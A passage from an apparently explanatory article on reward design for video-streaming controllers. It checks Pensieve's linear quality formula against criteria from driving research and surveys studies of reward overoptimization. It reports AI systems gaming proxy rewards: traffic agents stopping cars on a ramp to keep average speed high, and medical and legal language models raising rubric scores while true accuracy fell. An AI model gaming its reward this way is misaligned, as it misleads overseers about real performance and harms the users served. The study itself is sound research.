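From this, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which each reward would score driving no higher than not driving. For all nine rewards, that rate was at least as high as the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

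The linear formula does poorly on both checks. In Pensieve's linear version, about seven minutes of sharper picture make up for a one-minute freeze. The logarithmic version does better. Over ten minutes of video in four-second chunks, steady playback at 1.85 Mbps scores 273 points, while playback at 4.3 Mbps with a one-minute freeze scores 240.

The safe option in the gamble is the same steady playback, which scores 277.5 points on the linear version. Playback at 4.3 Mbps scores 645 points without a freeze and 129 with a two-minute one. The two options have equal expected scores when the risk of a freeze is 71% (p = 0.29), so a controller maximising the score would take the gamble at any lower risk. On the logarithmic version, the threshold is 40%. Researchers would have to ask viewers what risk they would accept, but few seem likely to accept either figure. Controllers seldom face such a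 choice, so this fault in the formula may not often affect playback.

The table applies all eight checks. Failing one of the first four indicates a definite problem, while failing one of the others is a warning.

| Check | How the linear formula does |
|---|---|
| Does it reward methods instead of results? | Partly: bitrate is a means to a good picture |
| Does it share people's clear preferences? | The linear version fails on long freezes |
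| Does it accept reasonable risks? | Probably not |
| Does it encourage behaviour nobody wants? | Yes: repeated stalling to avoid quality changes |
| Does it omit anything important? | Start-up delay, data use, sound |
| Does it count anything twice? | A brief drop loses quality points and incurs change penalties |
| Did designers tune it by trial and error? | Unclear for Pensieve; openly so in Facebook's search |
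| Do papers describe it fully? | Not always: one 2025 paper appears to swap two weights |

In all eight driving papers that describe how the reward was designed, the researchers tuned it until the car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that such tuning may suit one learning program and one length of training, with unknown effects elsewhere. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand for a domain as complex as driving. Streaming is simpler, since anyone can score a session with a calculator.

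### Does more optimisation make things worse?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. When they gave the learning programs more power, mainly through larger neural networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

A program controlling some of the cars merging onto a highway was rewarded for average speed, a proxy for the true aim of short journeys. With a small network, the program let its cars merge, but with a larger one it stopped them on the ramp. This left their passengers stuck but kept average speed high, because the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving fast. In most cases of such harm, the proxy and true reward were still positively correlated.

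As networks grew, the true result worsened for only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong thing. In one of the apparently harmless cases, longer training did lower the true reward. Nine examples are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is encouraging for the linear formula, which mostly measures the right things but gives them doubtful weights. Its use of bitrate in place of picture quality is more worrying, because that is a case of measuring the wrong thing.

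In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, its gold score rose with the square root of its distance from the starting policy and later declined.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how this depends on the amount of preference data by training imitations on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, a reward learned from 1,350 rated items supports a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and ten times as many items would raise that limit only to 4.4. They assume in this model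 that a rating of one item gives no information about any other. In streaming, clips with similar faults tend to get similar ratings, so adding ratings may raise the limit by more than this.

Several experiments show this decline in language models trained with hand-built rewards. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model earned points for meeting a list of criteria. Its score on a more trusted measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its training score rose to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points.

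*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the closest match to the linear formula, a reward that added separate points for searching, giving citations and using the right format. The reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. As in the streaming formula, a high score on one term could offset a low score on another. But citations and formatting are only signs of a good answer, whereas viewers care about stalls and picture quality for their own sake. Knox and colleagues draw the same distinction. Giving up some of one real goal to gain more of another can be worthwhile if the weights are right, but giving up a real goal to gain a sign of success isn't.

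Optimising a faulty proxy doesn't always make the true result improve and then worsen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true result could also improve throughout, worsen from the start, or worsen and then recover. An average can also hide harm. In the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (2026), the robots completed more tasks while one kind of mistake became more common. LingXi's average gain could hide extra stalls for its most patient viewers, though its published trial doesn't show whether this happened.

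Nobody appears to have plotted viewers' ratings as a controller trains on the linear formula, so streaming has no curve to compare with these. Streaming also leaves less room for optimisation, because a controller has only a few files to choose from, while a language model can keep moving towards stranger text. Anyone who knows the future network speeds can calculate the highest possible score, and Pensieve was already within 15% of it in 2017.

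In a 2019 pair test, Duanmu and colleagues compared clips that maximised KSQI with clips that maximised the linear formula, and viewers generally preferred the KSQI clips. The test didn't include a simple rule such as the buffer-based one, so it doesn't show whether maximising the linear formula left viewers worse off than hardly optimising at all.
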